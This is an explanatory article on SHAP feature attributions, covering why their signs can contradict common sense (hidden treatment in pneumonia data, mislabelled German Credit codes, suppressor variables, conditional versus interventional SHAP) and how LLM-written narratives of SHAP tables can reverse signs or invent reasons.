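# Counterintuitive SHAP values: should a written explanation follow them or correct them?

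## What does a SHAP value say, and what does a narrative add?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input a number that is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. More recently, researchers have used large language models to rewrite the numbers as a few sentences for readers without training in statistics. A SHAP value's sign sometimes contradicts common sense, and the narrative must then either repeat something that sounds wrong or depart from the number it should explain.

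### How SHAP divides a prediction

The models discussed here work on tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a student, and each column is a feature, or input, such as weekly study hours or the number of past failures. The model learns from rows with known outcomes and then returns a number for a new row, for example the probability that a student will pass. Much of the research on prose explanations uses random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. Nobody can tell why a forest made a prediction by reading a hundred trees, so the user needs a summary.

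SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average prediction over a chosen set of reference cases (often the training data). This is the model's expected output before anything is known about the student. SHAP then reveals the student's features one at a time, and the resulting change in the expected prediction is each feature's marginal contribution.

A trained model needs a value for every feature, however, so computing SHAP values requires a way to predict from only some features without changing the model. *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, a set of LMU lecture slides, does this by averaging the model's output over the values that the unknown features could take. Programs draw those values either independently of the known features (interventional SHAP) or given the known features (conditional SHAP).

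The size of a feature's marginal contribution can depend on which features were added before it. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* demonstrates this with a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. Henry, a 47-year-old first-class passenger, paid a fare of 25. Across 25 random feature orders, the contribution of his fare ranged from −0.032 to +0.070, because the fare's effect on the prediction depends on whether his class has already been added.

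Shapley's rule removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Write *v*(*S*) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known, and *p* for the number of features. The SHAP value of feature *i* is then

φᵢ = (1 / p!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all p! orders and *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in each order. Many orders share the same *S*. Grouping them gives the form that Lundberg and Lee print, with a sum over all sets *S* that leave out *i*:

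φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* precede *i*. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before *i* and (p − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With 30 features, there are over 500 million possible sets *S* for each feature, so software either samples orders or, for tree models, uses a faster algorithm.

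Whatever the order, the steps lead from the baseline to the final prediction. The marginal contributions therefore sum to the distance between the two, and so do their averages:

prediction − baseline = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that an older method, Saabas values, also has it, even though that method considers only the one order in which a decision tree tests the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of handling absent features, Shapley values are the only additive explanation that satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that an absent feature receive zero. Consistency requires that a feature's value not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

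These guarantees concern fair accounting, and none of them requires a SHAP value's sign to match common sense, or even to match the sign of most of the contributions it averages. For example, the median contribution of Henry's fare over the 25 orders was −0.009, so the fare lowered his predicted chance of survival in at least half of them, but the average was +0.002. A table that prints only the average would show the fare as slightly raising his predicted chance. The chapter advises caution with such values when two features interact, as fare and class do in this model.

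### How to read the sign

In a linear model the order makes no difference, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that a model predicts

pass probability = 0.50 + 0.04 × study hours − 0.10 × past failures

and that the reference students study 5 hours a week and have 0.3 past failures on average. The baseline is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.67. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its average. (Their formula prints the intercept, here 0.50, as the starting point, but the contributions only add up if they start from the average prediction.) A student who studies 3 hours and has never failed gets these values:

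| Feature | Student's value | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 3 | 5 | 0.04 × (3 − 5) = −0.08 |
| Past failures | 0 | 0.3 | −0.10 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.03 |

The prediction is 0.67 − 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.62, the same as the model's own formula gives.

Study hours have a negative SHAP value here, even though more studying raises the model's prediction, because this student studies for 3 hours compared with the reference students' 5. A fourth hour would raise the prediction to 0.66 and shrink the SHAP value to −0.04. Past failures have a positive value because failures lower the prediction and this student has none. In both rows the sign describes the effect of the student's particular value, which a careless reader could mistake for the effect of having more of the feature.

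The sign also depends on the reference students. If they studied only 2 hours on average, the baseline would drop to 0.55 and the same 3 hours would have a SHAP value of +0.04, even though the model, the student and the prediction of 0.62 would be unchanged.

Causal readings of SHAP values go wrong for a different reason. A model trained to predict will use any pattern that helps it predict, whether or not the feature causes the outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a model trained on data from 10,000 simulated customers of a subscription product, for whom the true causes of renewal were known. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. The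 pattern was still useful for forecasting, because the people who most need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, but it does not show that adding bugs would increase renewals. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), lists unjustified causal interpretation among practitioners' common mistakes.

A SHAP value therefore measures only how much a feature's value moved one model's prediction up or down, compared with the reference cases and averaged over all orders of adding the features. This is cumbersome to explain to a student or a loan applicant, and it doesn't explain why the feature had that effect.

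### How a table becomes a narrative

Early systems for putting SHAP values into words used smaller language models fine-tuned only to summarise the table of values. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023; "XAI" stands for explainable AI), Martens, Hinns and colleagues instead wanted a narrative, a prose explanation of one prediction that reads as a connected account. Lay readers mostly found the results convincing. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset and its features, an explanation of what SHAP does, the predicted class, and whether the prediction had been correct. They then asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have reached this result, in at most eight sentences and covering only the features with the largest SHAP values. The prompt ended with a table of each feature's value and SHAP value.

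Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, refined this recipe, and later work has largely kept their version. The steps are:

1. A random forest makes a prediction for one case, and a SHAP program computes a value for every feature.
2. A script sorts the features by absolute SHAP value and keeps the top four. Each row holds the feature's name, its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average over the training set and a short description.
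3. The script puts this table into a prompt, together with background on the dataset, the predicted probability and rules for the text. The rules ask for about ten sentences without lists or tables, and for clear statements of each feature's rank and sign.
4. The narrator, meaning the language model that writes the narrative, returns the prose.

The column of averages gives context for each feature value. A narrator given only "3 hours, −0.08" has little basis for interpreting the 3 hours, but one also given an average of 5 can write that the student studies less than most. The datasets have up to about 40 features, so when the table is cut to four rows, the remaining SHAP values no longer add up to the difference between baseline and prediction. Those four values alone don't show how much of the prediction the narrative leaves out.

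One further rule in the prompt has large consequences. It tells the narrator to insert short suggestions as to why each feature could have contributed in the way it did. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues print an example about football, in which the forest gives a team a 55% chance of winning the Man of the Match award. The team scored 2 goals against an average of 1.3 (SHAP value +0.134) and made 8 attempts on goal against an average of 12.3 (−0.051). The narrative's statements come from different places:

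| Statement in the narrative | Basis in the narrator's input |
|---|---|
| The team scored 2 goals | Feature value |
| 8 attempts is a low number | Feature value compared with the average |
| The goals helped and the few attempts hurt | Signs of the SHAP values |
| The goals were one of the main reasons | Size of the SHAP values |
| Scoring is key to a team's performance | None; the narrator's general knowledge |

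Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call statements of the last kind assumptions. This one sounds harmless because it is true of football, but as an explanation of the model it has no more support than a false one would. A SHAP table records how far the prediction moved, but not which splits in the trees moved it or which facts about football put those splits there. The narrator supplies the missing explanation from whatever usually connects goals and awards. A cause that nothing in the narrator's input supports is an invented reason, so prompting for suggestions means asking for invented reasons. Most of them will go unnoticed because they agree with what the reader already thinks. But five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected that the stories rest on assumptions that need not be correct, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

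### Faithful to what?

Researchers in this area judge explanations by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what it explains. Plausibility is how reasonable it sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A narrative can be unfaithful in two ways, because it describes a SHAP table that in turn describes the model. The narrative may disagree with the table, or the table may disagree with the model.

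Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure only whether the narrative agrees with the SHAP table. They acknowledge this, reasoning that if the table is fully faithful to the model, a narrative that matches the table is too. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) makes the same assumption. The choice is practical because agreement with the table is easy to check automatically. A second language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the narrative gives for each feature, and a few lines of code compare these with the table. No equally simple procedure compares the table with the model. A narrative can therefore get a perfect score while repeating the table's errors about the model.

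For most features these distinctions make no practical difference. Scoring two goals helps a team, so readers expect a positive SHAP value, and the table shows one. The distinctions matter when a feature has a counterintuitive influence, meaning a SHAP value whose sign contradicts what most people would expect of that feature value.

He and Martens describe such a case from a dataset of secondary-school students, in which a random forest predicts whether each student will pass. One student had no family support, and the SHAP table gave this a positive value, meaning it raised the predicted chance of passing. The narrator, DeepSeek-V3-0324, wrote that the lack of support counted against the student. This is a reversal, a statement that a feature pushed the prediction in the opposite direction from its SHAP value.

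The plus sign is less strange when read in the same way as the study hours. It means that the information that this student lacks family support raised the forest's expected prediction, compared with the reference students and averaged over all orders. It does not mean that families should stop helping. The narrator's sentence may well be true of students in general, but as an account of this prediction it contradicts the only evidence the narrator had about the model.

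The prompt probably made the conflict worse. He and Martens adapted it from one by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which the narrator must give each feature's sign and also suggest why the feature had that effect. When the sign is expected, one sentence can do both. Here the narrator would have had to report that missing support helped and then suggest why. He and Martens attribute the reversal to the influence of common knowledge. That is their reading of one text, and language models also get signs wrong by accident, so the case illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how often common sense causes such errors.

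A reader would have had trouble catching the error. An earlier narrative by Martens and colleagues, about another student in the same dataset, opens with the student's "challenging time" and mentions that the family gives no educational support, although the mother has a higher education. In that context, almost anyone will take the missing support as a handicap, even though the sentence never states which way it moved the prediction. The lay readers in their survey received the narrative with a description of the features, and only the data scientists also saw the SHAP values.

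## Why can a SHAP value contradict common sense?

The plus sign for the student without family support could mean that the SHAP value is wrong, which the next section discusses. But SHAP tables that describe the model correctly can also contain counterintuitive influences. Sometimes the reader has misunderstood the sign. Often the model has learned something odd from its data, for instance because the records leave out a treatment or someone mislabelled a column, and occasionally the odd thing is true. A narrative needs different wording in each of these cases, and the sign alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

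### Signs misread as general effects

As with the study hours earlier, readers can mistake a SHAP value's sign for the effect of having more of the feature. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated 5,000 loan applicants and wrote the approval rule themselves, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a neural network on the data and computed SHAP values for John, one of the approved applicants. His largest positive value was for the number of late payments in the last two years, even though late payments count against applicants under the rule. John has no late payments, like the student without past failures, while the average applicant in the simulation has 12.

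Ragodos and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. For the student in the earlier linear example, this gives −0.08 / (3 − 5) = +0.04 per study hour and +0.03 / (0 − 0.3) = −0.10 per past failure, which are the model's weights. In a random forest, the result is only a rough average slope, and it becomes unreliable when the feature's value is close to its mean.

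John's marital status is harder to explain. The approval rule gives married applicants a small advantage and John is married, yet this feature had the most negative SHAP value. Half of the simulated applicants are married, so comparing John with the average applicant doesn't explain the negative sign. Either the SHAP estimate was off or the network learned this weak effect backwards. The network could have done so and still classified 86% of the test applicants correctly, because marital status matters little to its accuracy.

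### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known counterintuitive influence in machine learning is older than SHAP. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

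The rule described the data accurately. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The models could not take intensive care into account because it was not among the 46 features in the project dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe, which cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The benefit of the treatment therefore appeared to come from asthma.

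Patients could have died if such a model had been used for its intended purpose, because it would have marked asthma patients as low-risk and suggested sending them home, away from the care that kept their death rate low. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, on one dataset by a wide margin, but the researchers chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network too, such as retraining it without the asthma feature, but they worried that the network might contain other patterns of the same kind that nobody would know to look for.

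Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients and fitted a model that adds up one risk curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so its scores are relative to an average, much as SHAP values are. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but call for further investigation before anyone edits the model.

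### How good care can make asthma look protective

The following numbers are invented. Asthma raises the risk of death under both kinds of care, but most patients with asthma receive the better kind:

| | Risk under ordinary care | Risk under intensive care | Share in intensive care | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% |
| No asthma | 12% | 3% | 10% | 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1% |

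Overall, the patients with asthma die less often, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A model whose only feature is asthma predicts a 6.5% risk of death for patients who have it and 11.1% for those who don't. If one patient in ten has asthma, the baseline is 10.64%, and asthma gets a SHAP value of 6.5 − 10.64 = −4.14 percentage points. This value describes the model correctly. But if the hospital gave these patients ordinary care because of the 6.5% prediction, their risk would rise to 20%.

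Suppose now that the records include the type of care, so that a second model learns all four risks. For a patient with asthma in intensive care it predicts 5%. The interventional SHAP value of asthma is the average over the two possible orders:

- If asthma comes first, the program draws the type of care from all patients, 18% of whom are in intensive care. The expected prediction rises from 10.64% to 0.18 × 5% + 0.82 × 20% = 17.3%, a contribution of +6.66 points.
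- If intensive care comes first, the expected prediction is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.2%. Adding asthma raises it to 5%, a contribution of +1.8 points.

The average is +4.23 points, and intensive care gets −9.87. Asthma now has the sign that a doctor would expect, because one more column separates the disease from its treatment. (Conditional SHAP would still give asthma a negative value here, because knowing that a patient has asthma makes intensive care more likely; the next section takes up such disagreements.)

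### German Credit and its wrong labels

Other surprises come from clerical errors. The German Credit dataset contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975, of which 700 turned out well and 300 badly. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey that ranks it as the third most used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and researchers also test narrators on it. Two of its patterns look absurd. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 88.3% of the borrowers labelled "no checking account" were good risks, compared with half of those who had overdrawn their account. Borrowers with a "critical account" in their credit history also did better than those who had paid back everything on time.

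The labels come from the code table in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version that most people download. A corrected version followed 25 years later, based on work by Ulrike Grömping with German-language sources. Its page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that the old one "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". For credit history, matching the two code tables in order gives this:

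| Code | Label in 1994 | Corrected label | Loans | Coefficient for bad risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A30 | No credits taken, or all paid back duly | Delay in paying off in the past | 40 | 0 (reference) |
| A31 | All credits at this bank paid back duly | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | 49 | +0.46 |
| A32 | Existing credits paid back duly till now | No credits taken, or all paid back duly | 530 | −0.51 |
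| A33 | Delay in paying off in the past | Existing credits paid back duly till now | 88 | −1.02 |
| A34 | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | All credits at this bank paid back duly | 293 | −1.56 |

The counts and coefficients come from *German Credit Series* (Binder, Pfisterer and Lang, 2020), a tutorial that fits a logistic regression to the corrected data. Under the old labels, the coefficients make a critical account the best credit history a borrower can have, while under the corrected labels they rank credit histories almost exactly as a banker would expect. For example, the first borrower in the original file is 67 and has a loan of 1,169 Deutsche Mark. Hugging Face's *german credit from r*, which uses the old labels, lists this person as a good risk despite a critical account, but *Encoding and Scaling* (mlr-org, 2025), which uses the corrected labels, lists the same person as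 having repaid all credits at the bank.

The checking account probably has the same problem. "No checking account" is the last code in the 1994 table, while the last code in the corrected version stands for a balance of at least 200 Deutsche Mark or a regular salary. If the codes kept their order here as well, the 88.3% figure belongs to the bank's most solid customers. Someone could easily have defended the old label by arguing, for example, that people without an account at this bank must have one elsewhere. A narrator could give the same sensible reason, but it would be explaining a pattern that never existed.

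The SHAP values are still correct, because the model uses the codes, and A34 lowers the predicted risk whatever its label. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) makes the same point about another feature, saying that a labeling mistake leaves numerical results unchanged but can lead to counterintuitive explanations. For that feature, the old table swaps "foreign worker" and "not a foreign worker", so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. The survey also lists interpretability analyses of the original dataset as invalid. *SAFES* (2024) still printed the uncorrected credit-history labels five years after the correction.

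Wrong labels can also hide a surprise. The 1994 table orders the property labels from real estate to no property, and the corrected table reverses that order. In the regression by Binder and colleagues, owners of real estate are a worse risk than borrowers with no known property (+0.68). Someone using the old labels would probably have seen the opposite and accepted it as reasonable, so a plausible sign is no evidence that the labels are right.

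The property coefficient still needs an explanation. It may be due to chance, which is hard to judge because the coefficients are printed without standard errors. It could also be due to selection, because the data include only people the bank agreed to lend to. A borrower without property must have convinced the bank in some other way, perhaps through something that the 20 features don't record. That missing information would have the same kind of effect as the missing information about intensive care.

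The age of the data is also a problem for today's readers. One feature records whether the borrower had a landline, which may have been a sign of a settled household in the 1970s. A narrator that relies on present-day common sense has little reason to expect it to have any effect.

Some SHAP values contradict common sense because of how medical records are coded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that the staff assumed it was normal. Patients with a blood urea nitrogen level of 0 have a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order this test for people who look healthy. A narrator given a table with these values would have to explain why a heart rate of 0 lowers the predicted risk. The column of averages wouldn't help much, because it includes the zeros. If the measured heart rates averaged 130, the column would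 show about 12 beats per minute.

### Small groups and combined features

Some SHAP values have a surprising sign because the model had too few cases to learn from. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the predicted risk falls for patients over 100. The data contain very few patients aged 95 or more, and they think the drop is probably due to overfitting, that is, the model has fitted accidents of its training data. Similarly, only 37 of the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit are foreign workers, according to the corrected labels. In the regression by Binder and colleagues, these 37 are much better risks than everyone else, but a few more defaults among them could change that considerably.

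Interactions between features can give a SHAP value a surprising sign even with plenty of data. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer. Among those with cancer, the joint term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest, probably because some of them have had the disease since childhood. SHAP splits a joint term equally between its two features, provided that the features are independent and the term averages zero over each of them.

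Being under 50 lowers the model's risk score by 0.27. Suppose, to invent a number, that the combination of youth and cancer adds 0.60. Age receives half of that, so its SHAP value is −0.27 + 0.30 = +0.03, and this patient's youth slightly raises the predicted risk. A reader who knows that young people usually survive pneumonia will think the sign is wrong. A narrative could give the cancer as the reason, but a SHAP table with one value per feature doesn't show that the two features interact.

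### Patterns that are real but unexpected

Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, as expected for people with health problems, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, so they already receive regular care. The pattern is useful for predicting readmissions and doesn't need to be corrected.

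Whether a surprising pattern is an error can depend on what the model is for. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The SHAP value of asthma is the same for both uses, but an insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care they receive, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

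Family support may be an example of this. If parents mainly help children who are struggling, a student who gets no help is more likely not to need it. Lack of support would then predict that a student will do well, even though support helps the students who receive it. This is only a guess, and presenting it as the reason in a narrative would be making one up.

### SHAP values as claims about the world

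Researchers often use SHAP values to draw conclusions about the world. Ragodos and colleagues searched the business literature from 2018 to 2024 and found 150 papers that used SHAP or LIME, another method that gives each feature a signed weight. They judged that 42% of these papers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model, typically by claiming that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome because its SHAP value is positive. About three quarters of those papers appeared in top journals. Another 15% of the 150 were ambiguous. These percentages depend on how Ragodos and colleagues interpreted the wording, but even half as many would be a lot for professional data analysts.

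They also tested whether such conclusions would be correct for 100 applicants in their loan simulation. SHAP did worse than LIME at recovering the signs of the true effects. But the test counts John's positive value for late payments as a mistake because late payments generally have a negative effect. The result therefore shows that people shouldn't read SHAP signs as general effects, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SHAP describes the model correctly. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that people can use SHAP values to form hypotheses about the data but not to confirm them.

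Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, co-wrote the warning against causal readings by Dillon and colleagues. They write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". Besides the bug reports, their simulated subscription business has two misleading features. Customers with larger discounts renew less often because sales staff offer discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, but in the simulation a discount makes renewal slightly more likely. Advertising has no effect on renewal, but it has a positive SHAP value because it is correlated with heavy use and recent upgrades, which do have an effect.

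The advertising result may be the more dangerous one because nobody would question it, whereas a surprising sign at least prompts people to investigate. Dillon and colleagues note that a company could easily raise its advertising budget and discover the mistake only when renewals failed to increase.

### How to tell the causes apart

The quickest check is to count how often the outcome occurred in the training data for each value of the feature, which needs no model. If the raw rates are as surprising as the SHAP value, the pattern is in the data, and the next step is to read the documentation. In German Credit, the 88.3% rate for "no checking account" would have been a good reason to look for a corrected code table. If the raw rates look normal, the cause is more likely to be an interaction, a correlation between features or a badly fitted model.

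Repeating the count within groups can reveal more. In the invented asthma example, separate rates for each type of care would show that asthma raises the risk, but only if someone recorded the type of care.

Held-out data, which the model did not see in training, help to detect overfitting, because a pattern that comes from a handful of unusual cases will probably not appear in them. However, they may not reveal the effect of hidden treatment. Caruana and colleagues tested their pneumonia model on 4,352 held-out patients who had received the same kind of care as the training patients, and it was the most accurate of the models they compared, even with the asthma effect in it. Only data from patients treated differently would expose the problem, and withholding intensive care to collect such data would be unethical.

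Retraining shows how stable a sign is. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew error bars from the variation. The bars were wide for the oldest patients, which is one reason to distrust the drop in risk after age 100. They suggest training on a new sample to see whether an odd jump in risk at age 86 persists. A sign that flips between runs isn't worth explaining, but one that persists could still come from a wrong label or a hidden treatment, since every sample from the same records shares these problems.

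Domain experts can supply what the records leave out. In Dillon and colleagues' scenario, the analysts first check their code for errors and then ask business partners, who explain both the bug reports and the discounts. But experts can find a reason for almost anything, including the good repayment record of borrowers with a "critical account". It is safer to treat their answer as a hypothesis and ask what else would be true if it were correct. If intensive care explains the asthma effect, admission records should show that patients with asthma received it more often.

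For the student without family support, one would first check whether students without it pass more often than students with it. If they do, a teacher may know whether parents tend to step in after bad grades. One could then compare students with similar earlier results. If the advantage disappears among them, the forest was probably using missing support as a sign that a student was already doing well.

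## Can the SHAP value itself mislead?

The surprising signs so far mostly came from the data, the model or the reader, but the SHAP value itself can also mislead. Two standard ways of computing it can give a feature opposite signs for the same model and the same case. A correctly computed value can be zero for the one feature that determines the prediction. The sign can also change with the choice of reference cases, or after retraining, even if the model predicts just as well as before.

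### Interventional and conditional SHAP

As mentioned earlier, interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, while conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, takes the known ones into account. If x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the missing ones, the expected prediction *v*(*S*) is

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

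The two agree when the features are independent. An invented example shows what can happen when they are not. A model predicts students' mathematics grades from their score on a timed test with wordy questions (x₁) and their reading speed (x₂). All three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both features follow a normal distribution. Slow readers run out of time on the test, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The grade has a correlation of 0.6 with the test score and 0.3 with reading speed. The best linear prediction is then

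f = x₁ − 0.5 × x₂

One student is a standard deviation above average on both features, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. The prediction is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. For a linear model, each feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so the test score gets +1.0 and reading speed gets −0.5.

Conditional SHAP takes the correlation into account. Someone who knows only that the test score is 1 expects a reading speed of 0.8, so the expected prediction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Someone who knows only the reading speed expects a test score of 0.8, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The contributions in the two possible orders are:

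| Order | Test score | Reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Test score first | 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| Reading speed first | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0.3 − 0 = +0.3 |
| Average (conditional SHAP) | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Interventional SHAP | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Both versions add up to the prediction of 0.5, but reading speed lowers the prediction in one and raises it in the other. Neither contains an arithmetic error. A narrator that receives only the number cannot determine which version it came from.

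The same thing happens in the earlier asthma example, once the records include the type of care. Interventional SHAP gave asthma +4.23 percentage points for a patient in intensive care. With conditional SHAP, if asthma comes first, learning about it lowers the expected risk from 10.64% to 6.5%, a change of −4.14 points. If intensive care comes first, the expected risk is 4%, since half of the patients there have asthma, and learning about the asthma raises it to 5%, a change of +1 point. The average of the two changes is −1.57 points, so asthma looks protective again.

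### Suppressor variables

The negative weight on reading speed is counterintuitive because fast readers get better grades on average. But the test measures reading as well as mathematics, and subtracting some of the reading speed corrects for that. The test score alone explains 36% of the variation in grades, and adding reading speed raises this to 45%. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it removes unwanted variation from another feature.

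The sign is also true of the students if we compare those with the same test score. Among them, the faster readers get lower grades because they needed less mathematics to reach that score. The common-sense view that faster readers do better is true when we compare all students.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate a doctor testing for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, but breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes. A large breakfast nevertheless gets a negative Shapley value for diabetes. In this simulation, a patient with a reading of 135 has a 66% chance of diabetes after an average breakfast of 60 units, but only a 3% chance after 85 units, because the larger breakfast explains most of the high reading.

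Martin and Haufe used a conditional version of SHAP, which removed the surprising sign for reading speed but doesn't here. Interventional SHAP wouldn't remove it either, because any model that predicts well has to lower its estimate after a large breakfast. Their remedy, cc-Shapley, uses a diagram of which variables cause which. It treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand, so a high glucose reading no longer gives any information about diabetes or breakfast, and breakfast gets a value of zero.

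Zero is the right answer for a researcher who wants to know whether breakfast affects diabetes. But it would be an incomplete explanation of the prediction, because the size of the breakfast changed this patient's estimate from 66% to 3%. The method also needs a causal diagram without hidden common causes, and for many datasets nobody has one. The pneumonia records, for instance, didn't include the treatment.

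### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether conditional or interventional SHAP is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional SHAP with a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that always have the same value, and it returns the first. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each input +0.25, even though the model ignores the second. Interventional SHAP gives the first +0.5 and the second 0.

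Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things those inputs describe. Changing one input by hand leaves the others as they were, so a program that measures its influence should draw the others independently of it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used independent draws only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" the software by bringing it closer to the definition.

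Interventional SHAP has its own weakness because it evaluates the model on cases that hardly exist. For the student with a test score of 1, it might draw a reading speed of −2, almost five standard deviations below what is usual for that score. A linear model handles this without trouble. But a random forest's training data included no such students, so its output for them is largely arbitrary and still enters the SHAP value.

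According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is why Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional SHAP for managing financial risk. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also prefers it for systems that learn by trial and error, because a system's reaction to an impossible situation has no clear meaning. It adds that models tend to use all their features to some degree, so the guarantee that an unused feature gets a SHAP value of zero matters less than it seems.

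Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

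This result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the output changes when you set that feature to its average, so one of the rankings was based on the same quantity that the test measured. The result still illustrates why an applicant who wants a different decision needs values that are true to the model. Improving a feature that the bank's model doesn't use won't help, however strongly it correlates with repayment.

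The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model, a lasso regression, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Values that are true to the data are more useful here because a biologist wants to learn about the genes, not this particular model.

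Conditional SHAP can also reveal indirect effects. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with the other features. An auditor could use this to check whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

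Chen and colleagues recommend interventional SHAP for most explanations of models. It also fits a narrative about why a model made a particular prediction. With conditional SHAP, the plus sign for the student without family support could appear even if the forest ignored family support, as long as students without it tended to have other features that raise the prediction.

### Can a decisive feature have a SHAP value of zero?

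Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have published a more fundamental criticism, which applies even when the features are independent and the SHAP values are exact. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) began by comparing the SHAP program's output with exact Shapley values for Boolean classifiers, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The two rankings of the features almost never matched. The researchers then found that the exact values had problems too.

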